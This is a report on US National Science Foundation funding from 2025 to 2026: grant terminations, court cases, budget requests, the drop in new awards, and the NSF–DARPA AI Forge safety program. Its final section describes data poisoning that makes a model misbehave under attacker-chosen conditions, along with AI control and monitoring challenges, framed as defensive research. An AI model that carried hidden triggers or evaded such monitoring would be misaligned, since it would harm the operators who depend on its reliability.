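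By May 21, 2025, NSF's own list of terminated grants had grown to 1,752, worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. The $1.4 billion is the grants' full value, so it overstates the loss. STEM Education accounted for 48 percent of the grants and 65 percent of the money. Nearly 200 of the terminations were at Harvard, so about 1,550 came from the search by topic and any other cuts.

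Counting a terminated grant at its full value can give a figure more than twice the actual loss. NSF had committed $881,188 to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of why people believe misinformation on social media, and had paid out $513,101, according to The Tech (2025). When NSF terminated the grant, the project had ten weeks left and $368,087 unspent.

Grant Witness counts the unspent balance of grants and leaves out those that NSF may have restored. On August 29, 2025, it listed 1,552 terminated grants with about $860 million unspent, and another 417 as "possibly reinstated", according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. Grant Witness includes suspended grants in its totals because Shan and her colleagues saw no practical difference between suspension and termination once NSF had reversed some terminations. Shan's article put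 the running total at over 2,600 grants on August 1, but this is probably a mistake, since the two figures from four weeks later add up to only 1,969.

The estimated loss had fallen to $693 million by Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). It rose to $762 million in June, mostly because the database changed how it calculates losses. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) explains that the database now fixes each grant's balance at the moment NSF first stopped it, so later payments and corrections no longer change the recorded loss.

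| Date | Source | Grants | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2025 | DOGE | 402 | $233 million | Claimed savings from the first wave |
| Late April 2025 | Nextgov/FCW | About 430 | $328 million | First wave, probably at full value |
| April 25, 2025 | UCLA | 1,107 | Not given | First two waves |
| May 21, 2025 | COSSA | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | NSF's list, including Harvard, at full value |
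| August 29, 2025 | Physics Today | 1,552 | $860 million | Unspent, without possible reinstatements |
| March 23, 2026 | Grant Witness | Not given | $693 million | Unspent, without reinstatements |
| June 16, 2026 | Scott | Not given | $762 million | The same, by the new method |

Another common estimate is that the terminations covered about $1.1 billion and 4 percent of active projects. NSF makes about 11,000 awards a year, so if they last four years on average, about 44,000 are active at once, and the 1,752 terminated awards are 4 percent of that. The $1.1 billion is between the full value on NSF's list and the later unspent balances, and is best treated as a rough figure for spring 2025.

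Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* gives a much larger total of about $3 billion unspent on more than 3,800 grants, but that total covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as well as NSF. Most of the money was for medical research.

### What happened to the SLES grants at Harvard and UCLA

Harvard had one of the two first-round SLES projects on generative AI, and UCLA shared the other with the University of Illinois. The available award records do not show whether NSF stopped either grant or later restored it.

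Public records could hardly settle the question for UCLA. The university posted its full list of suspended grants only internally, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). Suspensions do not appear in public grant data because they are not final actions (Ross, 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*). NSF has not updated its own list of terminations since June 2025, before the UCLA suspensions.

The suspensions covered 65 computing grants regardless of topic, so UCLA's part of the SLES project was probably among them if the grant was still active. In that case the interruption lasted less than two weeks. Illinois could have continued throughout if it had a separate award, as is usual for shared projects. Harvard's grant was at greater risk, because NSF terminated most of the university's grants and a court did not rule on them until September, four months later. A project can lose a postdoc or a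 summer's work in that time.

Some weak evidence suggests that work continued in the rest of the program. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies federal award records, lists a project on small self-driving cars, co-funded by Open Philanthropy and due to end in July 2027. Its award number begins with 26, which normally indicates a proposal from fiscal 2026. NSF may have reissued an older grant, as it can when a researcher changes universities. If so, NSF chose to keep an SLES project going well after the terminations.

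### Which court can restore a grant?

Researchers, universities, states and professional associations all sued. Their results differed largely because of a dispute about which court should hear them.

Nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has allowed it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a federal district court to overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful. But under the Tucker Act, claims for money owed under a contract generally belong in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims. A lawsuit over a terminated grant can be described either way, because the researcher may argue that NSF's decision was arbitrary while the government argues that she is really seeking the rest of the promised money.

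On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court largely sided with the government in a case about NIH grants. It held, five to four, that challenges to the grant terminations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to UCSF's *August 27 Federal Research Update*. A different five-to-four majority left in place a ruling against the NIH guidance behind the terminations. A district judge could therefore strike down a policy but probably could not order the agency to resume paying grants it had terminated under that policy.

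#### The University of California researchers

Six University of California researchers sued on June 4, 2025, on behalf of colleagues across the university's campuses. On June 23, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants while the case continued. Her order protected researchers who had received form letters with no explanation specific to their grant. NSF's letter said only that certain awards were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". The order also protected researchers who had lost grants because of the President's executive orders against DEI.

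NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions by June 30. The University of California has only ten campuses, so the order evidently helped partners elsewhere too. NSF gave back the unspent money but kept the original end dates, and told researchers who needed more time to apply for an extension.

On August 12 the court found that NSF's "immediate and indefinite suspension" of the UCLA grants violated Judge Lin's order, according to a later order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025). NSF had restored the grants by August 13. The 280 UCLA grants and the 114 earlier ones account for nearly all of the 417 grants that Grant Witness listed at the end of August as possibly reinstated.

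The researchers lost part of this protection after the Supreme Court's NIH decision. On December 23, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, paused the order for researchers who had received form letters, according to Bloomberg Government's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025). It confirmed the pause in May 2026. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the judges held that these researchers were essentially trying to enforce a promise of money, so the district court probably had no power to hear their claim.

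This leaves individual researchers in an awkward position, because the university is the party to the grant. In a separate opinion, Judge Morgan Christen reasoned that a claim about payment under a grant is contractual even if the person bringing it never signed the contract. If other courts agree, a professor may have to rely on her university to sue, and the university may have reasons to avoid a dispute with its largest source of research money.

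The DEI group won. The Ninth Circuit found that the agencies had chosen individual grants to cut because of the views they seemed to express, whatever program had funded them, and that this probably violated the First Amendment. The government argued in August 2026 that the First Amendment does not apply to grants awarded by competition, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. This argument has some merit, since nobody can choose among proposals without judging their content, but it is less persuasive when a grant has already been awarded and then loses its money for a reason unrelated to its quality.

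On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, but it is preliminary, and the Supreme Court did not endorse its reasoning.

The ruling does little for AI research. Projects such as Fiesler's and the deepfake work appear to have lost their grants because they studied misinformation, while the DEI group covers only terminations based on views about diversity and environmental justice. A University of California researcher with a similar grant would probably have to rely on the form-letter claim, which failed.

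UCLA's computing grants have better protection from a second case, brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and a coalition of faculty, staff and student groups and unions. On November 14, 2025, the same district court barred the administration from using funding cuts to force the University of California to adopt its positions. The order also reversed earlier NSF and NIH suspensions, and the administration later dropped its appeal, according to OccupySF's *Trump administration drops appeal of court order banning 'coercive' federal funding cuts*.

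#### Harvard, the states and the associations

Harvard won for similar reasons on September 3, 2025, when Judge Allison Burroughs in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the university for refusing its demands. She set the terminations aside, and the government appealed. Grant Witness's estimate fell by about $167 million between August 2025 and March 2026, which is consistent with the return of Harvard's NSF grants, although changes in spending data could explain some of the drop.

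Sixteen states led by New York asked a court in Manhattan to stop NSF from applying its new priorities and to restore grants at their universities. On August 1, 2025, Judge John Cronan refused to order either while the case continued, partly because he thought claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

The American Association of Physics Teachers and other scientific and teaching groups sued in Washington, DC, and faced the same obstacle. In September 2025, Judge Jia Cobb declined to order NSF to restore the grants. The decision let the agency go ahead with canceling over 1,700 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *NSF Lifts Grant Hold on Harvard After Media Inquiries*.

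The universities and researchers who won had evidence that the government was punishing an institution or a point of view, while plaintiffs who mainly argued that NSF had acted arbitrarily or against its legal duties recovered no funding. As a result, a researcher in California could have her terminated grant restored while a researcher in Colorado with a nearly identical terminated grant did not.

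### Berkeley and the quieter methods of 2026

For several months NSF ended few or no further grants. Grant Witness found no terminations or reinstatements in the week of March 23, 2026. In April, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they were baffled because they had received none, according to Ross.

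The 18 grants covered many subjects and several directorates, so NSF probably did not pick them by topic. NSF had terminated two of them in 2025 and then restored them under Judge Lin's order. Ross suspected that the administration was looking for a new way to act against a university whose researchers had beaten it in court. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Federal grants do require disclosure of foreign support, and NSF may have found real faults in some files. But if researchers with no foreign funding received the same accusation, NSF probably did not check each case carefully.

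Berkeley is a partner in two first-round SLES projects, but Ross does not say whether either was among the 18.

In May 2026, Grant Witness recorded NSF's first outright termination since 2025, of a grant that appeared to deal with diversity. According to Feedbagel, NSF also held back some grants to Harvard and other universities that year, and released them after The New York Times and other news organizations asked about them. Holds and suspensions are harder to challenge than the mass terminations of 2025 because outsiders may never learn of them. Ross has asked affected researchers to report holds and suspensions to Grant Witness.

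The Supreme Court's refusal in November 2026 does not settle the Berkeley dispute. The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerns grants that agencies ended because of the views they expressed, but NSF's stated reason for the Berkeley suspensions was foreign money. Researchers there would have to show that this reason was a pretext, or that the suspensions were another attempt to coerce the university.

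## The proposed budget cuts, what Congress enacted and the fall in new awards

For most computer scientists, the terminations of 2025 probably mattered less than the shortage of new grants that followed. *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (2026) estimated that the terminations affected about 2 percent of awards, half the usual estimate, and did little damage outside education and the social sciences. New awards fell to about a quarter below their recent average in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 NSF was on course for a further drop of about 30 percent. Congress gave the agency nearly as much money as before in both fiscal years.

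### The request for fiscal 2026

On May 30, 2025, the White House asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, 57 percent less than the 2024 budget of $9.06 billion. Engineering and STEM education would each have lost 75 percent, and polar research 11 percent. Funding for CISE, the computing directorate, would have fallen 65 percent, from $989 million to $346 million. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) projected that the number of people supported by its grants would drop from about 330,000 to 90,000, and the number of graduate students from 41,500 to 12,400.

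AI appeared to escape. NSF put it first among its "critical activities" and set aside $655 million for it, 3 percent more than in 2024. Yet CISE had provided more than half of NSF's AI money in 2024. Both things were possible because AI has no budget of its own. It is a label that NSF applies to spending in many directorates, and NSF moved some of the labelled money out of computing:

| Directorate | AI funding, 2024 ($ million) | AI funding, 2026 request ($ million) |
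|---|---|---|
| Computing (CISE) | 342.2 | 284.5 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.1 | 90.1 |
| Engineering | 77.8 | 83.2 |
| Biology | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| Social sciences | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| All others | 108.2 | 108.2 |
| Total | 635.7 | 655.2 |

CISE would have lost $58 million, or 17 percent, of its AI funding, while the others gained $77 million. A biologist who uses AI to predict how proteins fold might have found it easier to get a grant, but a professor who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar roads would normally apply to CISE.

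The proposal would have cut CISE's funding for non-AI computing research, such as networks, algorithms and hardware, by about 90 percent, from $647 million in 2024 to $62 million. AI's share of CISE would have risen from 35 percent to 82 percent. The cut would also have affected safety research, because a proof that a drone's controller stays within its limits relies on formal methods and control theory, and NSF may not have labelled such work as AI.

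NSF also applies these labels loosely. In the same table, CISE's money for AI and the five other priority technologies adds up to $362 million, more than the directorate's entire proposed budget, so NSF must have counted some projects under more than one heading. An agency can keep up the amount it reports under a label partly by applying that label to more of what it already funds.

A year later, AI was no longer protected from the proposed cuts. For fiscal 2027, NSF again requested $655.23 million for AI, but it now compared this with the $965 million it had planned to spend in fiscal 2025. That made the request a 32 percent cut, though the same amount had been a 3 percent increase the year before. AI funding had grown by half between 2024 and 2025, while CISE's budget shrank by almost 6 percent. The totals alone aren't enough to tell whether NSF funded much more AI research that year or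 put the AI label on more of its grants.

NSF also changed how it described the money. In 2025 it wrote that its investments would "advance the frontiers of trustworthy AI" and listed ethics and philosophy among the contributing fields. The corresponding passage for 2027 mentions neither trustworthiness nor ethics, and emphasizes American leadership, data and test sites for new AI systems.

### The administration's case and the reply

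NSF presented the first request as a response to a "constrained fiscal environment". NSF would concentrate on research that complements what companies do and could strengthen the economy. In September 2026 Stone added that industry and philanthropy now play a growing role in basic as well as applied research. NSF also says it wants to make larger and longer grants.

The point about industry has some merit in AI, where companies can afford experiments that no university could, but it is weaker for basic safety methods that any competitor could use for free.

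Larger grants explain little of the planned reduction in new awards. Under a nearly identical budget for 2027, NSF forecasts that the number of new research grants would fall from 5,800 to 2,100 and the success rate from 18 to 7 percent. The average grant would grow from about $577,000 over three years to about $700,000 over slightly more than three. At the old average size, the same money would pay for about 2,550 grants, so larger grants account for roughly 450 of the 3,700 lost, and the budget cut accounts for the rest.

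Researchers have mostly replied that the cuts fall on young people. Marcel Agüeros, the president of the American Astronomical Society, says in Zhang (2026), *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, that a typical grant exists "primarily to pay junior researchers to work on projects". Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, thinks the uncertainty is also harmful. A university may use its reserves to keep a laboratory going if it expects the loss of funding to be temporary, but this is harder to justify if the loss may be permanent.

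In May 2026, the Computing Research Association asked Congress for the highest possible NSF budget. It also opposed a plan to close the social sciences directorate, according to CGS's *President Trump's FY 2027 Budget Request*. That directorate matters to computer scientists because projects such as TRAILS depend on psychologists and policy researchers.

### What Congress enacted

Congress rejected most of the cut. In the summer of 2025, a House subcommittee approved about $7 billion, while the Senate's bill made only a small reduction, according to AERA's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals*. The law Congress passed in January 2026 provided $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than in 2024. The main research account received $7.1765 billion, the same as in each of the two previous years. Most of the reduction came from education funding, which fell by a fifth to $938 million.

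Congress accepted one of the proposed cuts in full. It reduced the account that pays for NSF's staff and operations from $448 million to the $355 million the White House had requested. NSF had justified that sum as "commensurate to the needs of NSF" with a total budget of $3.9 billion. The agency therefore had to distribute a nearly full research budget with an operating budget designed for distributing less than half as much.

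In the spending agreement, Congress also directed NSF to distribute its research money equitably and to keep every directorate within 5 percent of its 2024 level. For CISE, that meant at least about $940 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, directions this detailed usually appear in an explanatory statement that accompanies the law. Agencies normally follow such statements, but they are harder to enforce than the law itself.

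NSF did not keep to the limit. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's current plan for fiscal 2026 with its 2024 budget and found that all six traditional research directorates, including CISE, were down more than 5 percent. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent, biology 27, geosciences 22 and engineering 17. Those percentages imply that computing and the physical sciences together lost between 7 and 10 percent. CISE was therefore cut less than most directorates, but more than Congress intended.

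About a third of the $860 million matches the budget growth of the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products. TIP's budget rose 46 percent, to $901 million. Most of the rest went to polar programs, support services and agency-wide activities. University researchers can apply to TIP, but by law 41 percent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses.

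According to *Science* reporting cited by Widder, NSF was cutting hundreds of core programs by 20 to 30 percent or more in June 2026, months after Congress had passed the budget. Program officers were told in one internal memo to withdraw recommendations for grants awaiting approval and not to tell the researchers. Some NSF employees suspected the money would go to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative that pays teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones. NSF hasn't explained the cuts.

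### Paying for grants in advance

New awards had already begun to fall in fiscal 2025, mainly because NSF changed how it pays for grants. The agency committed about $8.17 billion that year, close to the 2024 level, but the number of new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800, according to *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*, a summary of another *Science* analysis. NSF made 1,100 new continuing grants, which it pays in yearly instalments, down from 2,600 the year before. It also paid future instalments on some older grants early.

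Suppose NSF has $100 million a year for four-year grants of $1 million each. If it pays in equal yearly instalments, each grant takes $250,000 from the first year's budget, so NSF can start 400 grants that year. Those grants would then use the whole budget for the next three years, and NSF could start no others until they ended. If it instead commits the full amount of each grant at the start, it can start 100 grants every year. Either method would produce 400 grants over four years.

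In practice, NSF has grants of all ages. A program with a steady $100 million a year that pays in instalments can start 100 grants annually. It spends $25 million on the new ones and $75 million on grants from the previous three years. If it decides to pay for all new grants in full, it still owes the instalments on the old ones:

| Year after the switch | Owed on older grants | New grants paid in full | New grants without the switch |
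|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 million | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | $50 million | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | $25 million | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | None | 100 | 100 |

The program starts 250 grants over the four years instead of 400, but it has eliminated $150 million in commitments from future budgets. If it also pays off the older grants early, as NSF did in some cases, the drop in new grants is steeper at first and ends sooner. The actual fall in 2025 was much smaller than in this example because NSF was already paying for most new grants in full.

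The Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which supports students directly, changed in the same way. NSF used to fund a fellowship's three years one at a time. In 2025 it committed the money for all three at the start, so each new fellowship took 2.3 times as much money as before, Grant Witness (2026) found. The number of fellowships fell from 2,300 to 1,500, even though the total committed to new ones rose. The program has since recovered, with nearly 2,600 awards by April 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

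There is a reasonable argument for paying in advance. If the budget in the example fell by 57 percent to $43 million, a program using instalments would owe $75 million on existing grants and could not pay it, while a program that had already paid in full would owe nothing and could start 43 new projects. An NSF employee told *Science* that the change was one of several meant to reduce the agency's future obligations in case the proposed cut went through.

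Committing grants in full was a sensible precaution in the summer of 2025, when nobody knew what Congress would do. It became harder to defend in January 2026, after Congress had refused the cut, though the White House asked for almost the same cut again three months later. Clearing future obligations also makes a large cut easier to carry out, because the cut would visibly harm fewer existing projects. Universities gain less security from the change than it might seem, because NSF can still terminate a fully committed grant.

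### How far new awards fell

Published counts differ somewhat, depending on whether they include fellowships, renewals and grants that moved with a researcher to another university, but they all show the same decline.

| Period | New awards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average, fiscal 2021–2024 | 11,380 | AAU |
| Fiscal 2025 | 8,650 | Ross |
| Fiscal 2026, to mid-June | About 3,500 | Ross |
| Fiscal 2026, to August 19 | 5,684 | 文 |
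| Fiscal 2026, full-year projection | About 6,100 | 文 |

The Association of American Universities (AAU) represents large research universities. The figure for 2025 was the lowest since 1985, according to Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*. He also calculated that the full planned budgets of the new awards totaled about $6 billion, over 25 percent less than the year before. The projection for 2026 is 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. It comes from 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, and includes about 400 grants that were then awaiting processing.

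House Republicans said at a hearing in June 2026 that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years. That could be true even as new awards fell sharply, because the total includes money for older grants. The claim became less plausible later. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind its usual pace nine days before the fiscal year ended.

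Advance payment continued to reduce the number of new awards in 2026, when NSF staff said they could no longer pay most grants in instalments. But the largest cause was that the White House had begun withholding about $1 billion of NSF's budget, most of it for a project called Grand Research Challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. The core programs could not use this money, which was held in a central account. New awards in 2025 averaged about $700,000, so $1 billion would have paid for roughly 1,400 more, over half of the projected drop of about 2,550 from 2025 to 2026.

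The withheld billion dollars may still reach researchers. NSF normally has two years to commit its research money, so it can award what is left from fiscal 2026 until September 30, 2027. But if it spends the money on a few large challenges, those awards will not replace 1,400 ordinary grants on subjects that researchers chose themselves.

In *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, an NSF spokesperson told Physics Today that a lapse in federal funding in the autumn of 2025 had affected the timing of awards. The shutdown probably explains some of the slow start, but it can't explain why the agency still expected so few awards by the end of September.

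New awards fell in every directorate, including CISE, but not equally. As of early September, astronomy grants were down by half and physics grants by only 13 percent. The social sciences had received 84 new awards by mid-August, about 11 percent of the usual number. These went mainly to AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, economics and political science got none. Social scientists could therefore still win grants to study AI, but had little chance of funding for the broader research on institutions and inequality that such studies might draw on.

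### Fewer staff and no director

By early 2026 NSF had lost about a third of its staff in a year, and Brass wrote in April that it had hired nobody since the administration took office. It was also not replacing departing rotators, the scientists on loan from universities who run many of its programs for a few years and then return to research. The remaining program directors were overworked, and some were managing programs in fields where they had no contacts. Because program directors choose the reviewers, the lack of contacts matters most for small or unusual subjects, where an outsider may not know who is qualified to judge a proposal.

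A reorganization and a move added to the disruption. NSF abolished all 37 of its divisions and removed rotators from supervisory jobs, according to Widder. It also moved to a smaller headquarters in Alexandria, Virginia. Brass expected the move to delay grants beyond the delay from the shutdown. The annual totals don't show how many awards were lost to each change, but fewer and busier staff would have struggled to catch up after a late start.

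NSF's leadership has also been unstable. The agency has had no confirmed director since Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. In April 2026 the administration dismissed the National Science Board, which is supposed to govern the agency. Stone, who has been performing the director's duties, will leave at the end of 2026.

The White House nominated Jim O'Neill to direct NSF, but in November 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the committee responsible, canceled the vote on him. Cassidy's objections concerned O'Neill's time as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not his plans for NSF. The White House still appeared to support him, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), but any vote will probably have to wait for the new Senate, which Democrats will control from January. Until then, NSF may have no one with the authority to resist pressure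 over which grants it funds.

### The fiscal 2027 budget

In April 2026 the White House requested $3.96 billion for NSF's regular budget in fiscal 2027, plus a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. News reports that include the ship give a total of almost $4.9 billion, which makes the cut to the rest of NSF look smaller than it is. CISE would receive $346.27 million, the same as in the previous request.

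About $96 million of that is for research infrastructure, which in computing includes shared supercomputers, and would not be available for research grants. The remaining $250 million is less than the $280 million a year that NSF expected to spend on Future CoRe alone, and it would also have to cover CISE's other programs. The request would close the social sciences directorate and move its grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of NSF.

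Congress again seems unwilling to go that far. House appropriators backed a cut of 20 percent, which would leave about $7 billion. The Republican-led Senate committee published a draft on November 12 with a modest increase (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Widder (2026) wrote in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the appropriations committees had never stopped defending the agency. That is generous to the House committee, given the cut it backed, but both chambers have rejected the White House's figure two years in a row.

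As of early December 2026, neither proposal is law, and NSF is operating under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. According to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, the same law blocks a planned change to federal grant-making that would give political appointees control over science funding. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that such protections are as unsettled as the funding levels. Both matter to researchers because in fiscal 2026 Congress gave NSF's research account as much money as before, yet the agency still expected to make barely half the usual number of awards.

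## What NSF has funded for AI safety since mid-2025

In July 2025, the White House gave NSF a role in a new AI safety research program, less than two months after proposing to cut the agency's budget by more than half. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's list of AI policies, called for work on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working when someone tries to make it fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, would lead the program in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models.

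The result is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA announced on June 1, 2026. Like the SLES investigators who met at Penn, the two agencies argue that companies neglect some problems because solving them isn't profitable, but the problems in AI Forge are military ones. According to the program's research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, national security requires AI that works in life-or-death situations, acts faster than people can supervise, and meets strict certification standards. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, TIP, was the agency's spokesman for the program. SLES had come from a different directorate, CISE.

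### The research agenda

The agenda contains 15 challenges, five in each area. They came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA mentions no university researchers among the participants, although universities will do the work. The control challenges are about keeping AI systems doing what people intend as the systems become more capable and independent.

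One interpretability challenge is to find explanations that identify causes. Suppose a model labels ships in satellite images, and an internal unit is active nearly every time it reports a warship. The unit may detect warships, or it may respond to naval harbors and have no effect on the answer. A researcher can set the unit to a low value and rerun the same images. If the model still reports the same warships, the unit probably wasn't the cause, although another unit may have taken over its role.

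NDIF, the NSF-funded service for studying large models, already lets researchers run experiments like this. DARPA wants methods reliable enough for an operator to predict what a model will do under stress and to notice when its internal logic changes during use. Meeting that goal is much harder, because an experiment on one set of images shows only which units mattered for those images.

Another challenge is finding the cause of failures that build up over many steps, in systems whose internals the investigators cannot see. For example, an AI agent that orders aircraft parts might read an outdated stock list at step 12 and order the wrong parts at step 180. Because agents can behave differently each time, the investigators would rerun the task from step 12 a hundred times with the outdated list and a hundred times with a corrected one. If the agent ordered the wrong parts in 60 runs with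 the outdated list and only 5 with the corrected one, the outdated list was a major cause.

But if nobody suspected the list, the investigators might have to test every step. Testing 180 steps with 100 reruns each would take 18,000 reruns, so a practical method would have to narrow the search. DARPA also asks for tools that monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records, so that operators can work out who or what was responsible.

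The first robustness challenge deals with poisoned training data. An attacker slips altered files into the huge collections that developers gather from the internet, and the finished model misbehaves only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that such collections are clean. It also warns that a small number of files can be enough, however large the collection is. If 500 files suffice, they are one in every 2,000 files in a collection of a million, but one in every 2 million in a collection of a billion, which makes them harder to find.

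DARPA therefore asks researchers to limit the damage, for example by proving how much influence a suspect part of the data can have. One known way to do this for simple classifiers is to divide the data among 51 models, so that each file affects only one of them, and let the models vote. Ten poisoned files can then change at most ten votes. If 36 models would have answered yes, at least 26 still will, which is a majority. SLES investigators were interested in this kind of worst-case guarantee, but the method doesn't scale to frontier language models. Training 51 of them would be far too expensive, and each would learn from only a small part of the data.

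### How a university takes part

A university first joins the AI Forge forum, through which universities, companies and government agencies are supposed to choose, fund and manage projects. In June 2026, DARPA asked each interested university for a single response, approved by a senior administrator, describing its expertise and facilities. Researchers could not respond individually, so the University of Colorado's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked those on campus to send their details to a central office. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. GovSignals' *AI Forge* invites other universities to apply through an online portal, even if they have no federal contract.

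Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, and GovSignals, a company, runs the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how the forum selects projects:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the forum's members. Each university may submit one abstract per round, of up to five pages, on one challenge.
2. A Governing Council picks the teams that will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
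3. After the presentations, the council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but doesn't say who sits on the council. All of the sponsors except NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence bodies.

AI companies have more influence on AI Forge than Amazon had on the fairness program. They helped choose the problems, belong to the forum, and may advise DARPA on the universities' responses. NSF expects the forum to give academics access to frontier-scale models, computing power and expertise. In return, DARPA offers companies the help of university researchers, "national security credibility" and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies know a lot about how their models fail,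 so their advice is valuable. But they have an interest in which tests the government adopts, because their products may have to pass them.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request to universities, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. The limit in the first round was $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Computing is extra, and each team estimates how much it will need. NSF's announcement gives neither a total budget nor the agency's own contribution.

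Competition could be severe. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, with calls about every six months. If all 129 institutions now in the forum submitted an abstract to both calls in a year, and DARPA made ten awards, about 4 percent of the abstracts would succeed, far below NSF's usual rate. Large universities also have to hold an internal contest first, because two teams on the same campus cannot both apply.

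The lead researcher and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers, including students and postdocs, may take part in other roles if they are approved before the pitch phase.

These projects will be subcontracts with Riverside Research instead of ordinary NSF grants, so the conditions NSF used to terminate grants in 2025 may not apply. The projects may be no safer from cancellation, though, because the federal government usually keeps the right to end its contracts early when it no longer wants the work.

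### What AI Forge had awarded by December 2026

No AI Forge awards appear to have become public by early December 2026, six months after the program launched. The first round had closed by August, when GovSignals listed no active projects or published results. DARPA's program page listed no awards in October. The council may have chosen teams whose subcontracts are still being negotiated, but there is no known research yet by which to judge the program.

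DARPA promised to update the agenda every six months, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* already presents a second version, with nine challenges. The new version adds a fourth area, AI assurance, for evidence that a system can still be trusted as conditions change. This area includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which the first agenda had put under interpretability. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge, so a team that missed the first round may have to reframe a proposal on that subject.

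In late November, the site still listed October 23 as the date the next schedule would appear. Either the second round was late or nobody had updated the page.

### AI Forge compared with SLES

AI Forge is the closest thing NSF has to a successor to SLES, but the two programs differ in almost every respect:

| | SLES | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Money per project | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | $750,000 to $3 million or more, with a $1.5 million limit in the first round |
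| Duration | Up to three or four years | Up to one year |
| Who sets the problems | Researchers, within NSF's rules | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, with advice from AI companies and security agencies |
| Openness of results | Ordinary academic publication and a short public report | Open-source licenses expected |
| Adversaries | Research on defenses excluded | One of the main subjects |
| Purpose | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | National security |

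AI Forge fits frontier models better than SLES does. Few SLES projects dealt with generative AI, while most of the AI Forge challenges apply directly to large models or to agents built on them. Including adversaries also makes sense, because people constantly attack language models, and safeguards that fail under attack are of little use.

The promised access to company models could matter even more. Matthew Marge, who runs the program at DARPA, argues that some research needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, which companies and universities struggle to combine alone. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shared his call for responses and described AI Forge as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. That argument is reasonable for people who worry about catastrophes, because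 armed forces may give AI systems unusually dangerous powers.

It is less certain how much access researchers will get. In the first round, teams were to use cloud services and estimate the computing or "model credits" they needed. Credits usually pay for sending a model questions and receiving its answers. That would be enough to study long failures through the model's answers, but the challenge on causes requires access to its internal values. Unless companies also provide that access, interpretability teams will probably have to use open-weight models, as NDIF's users do.

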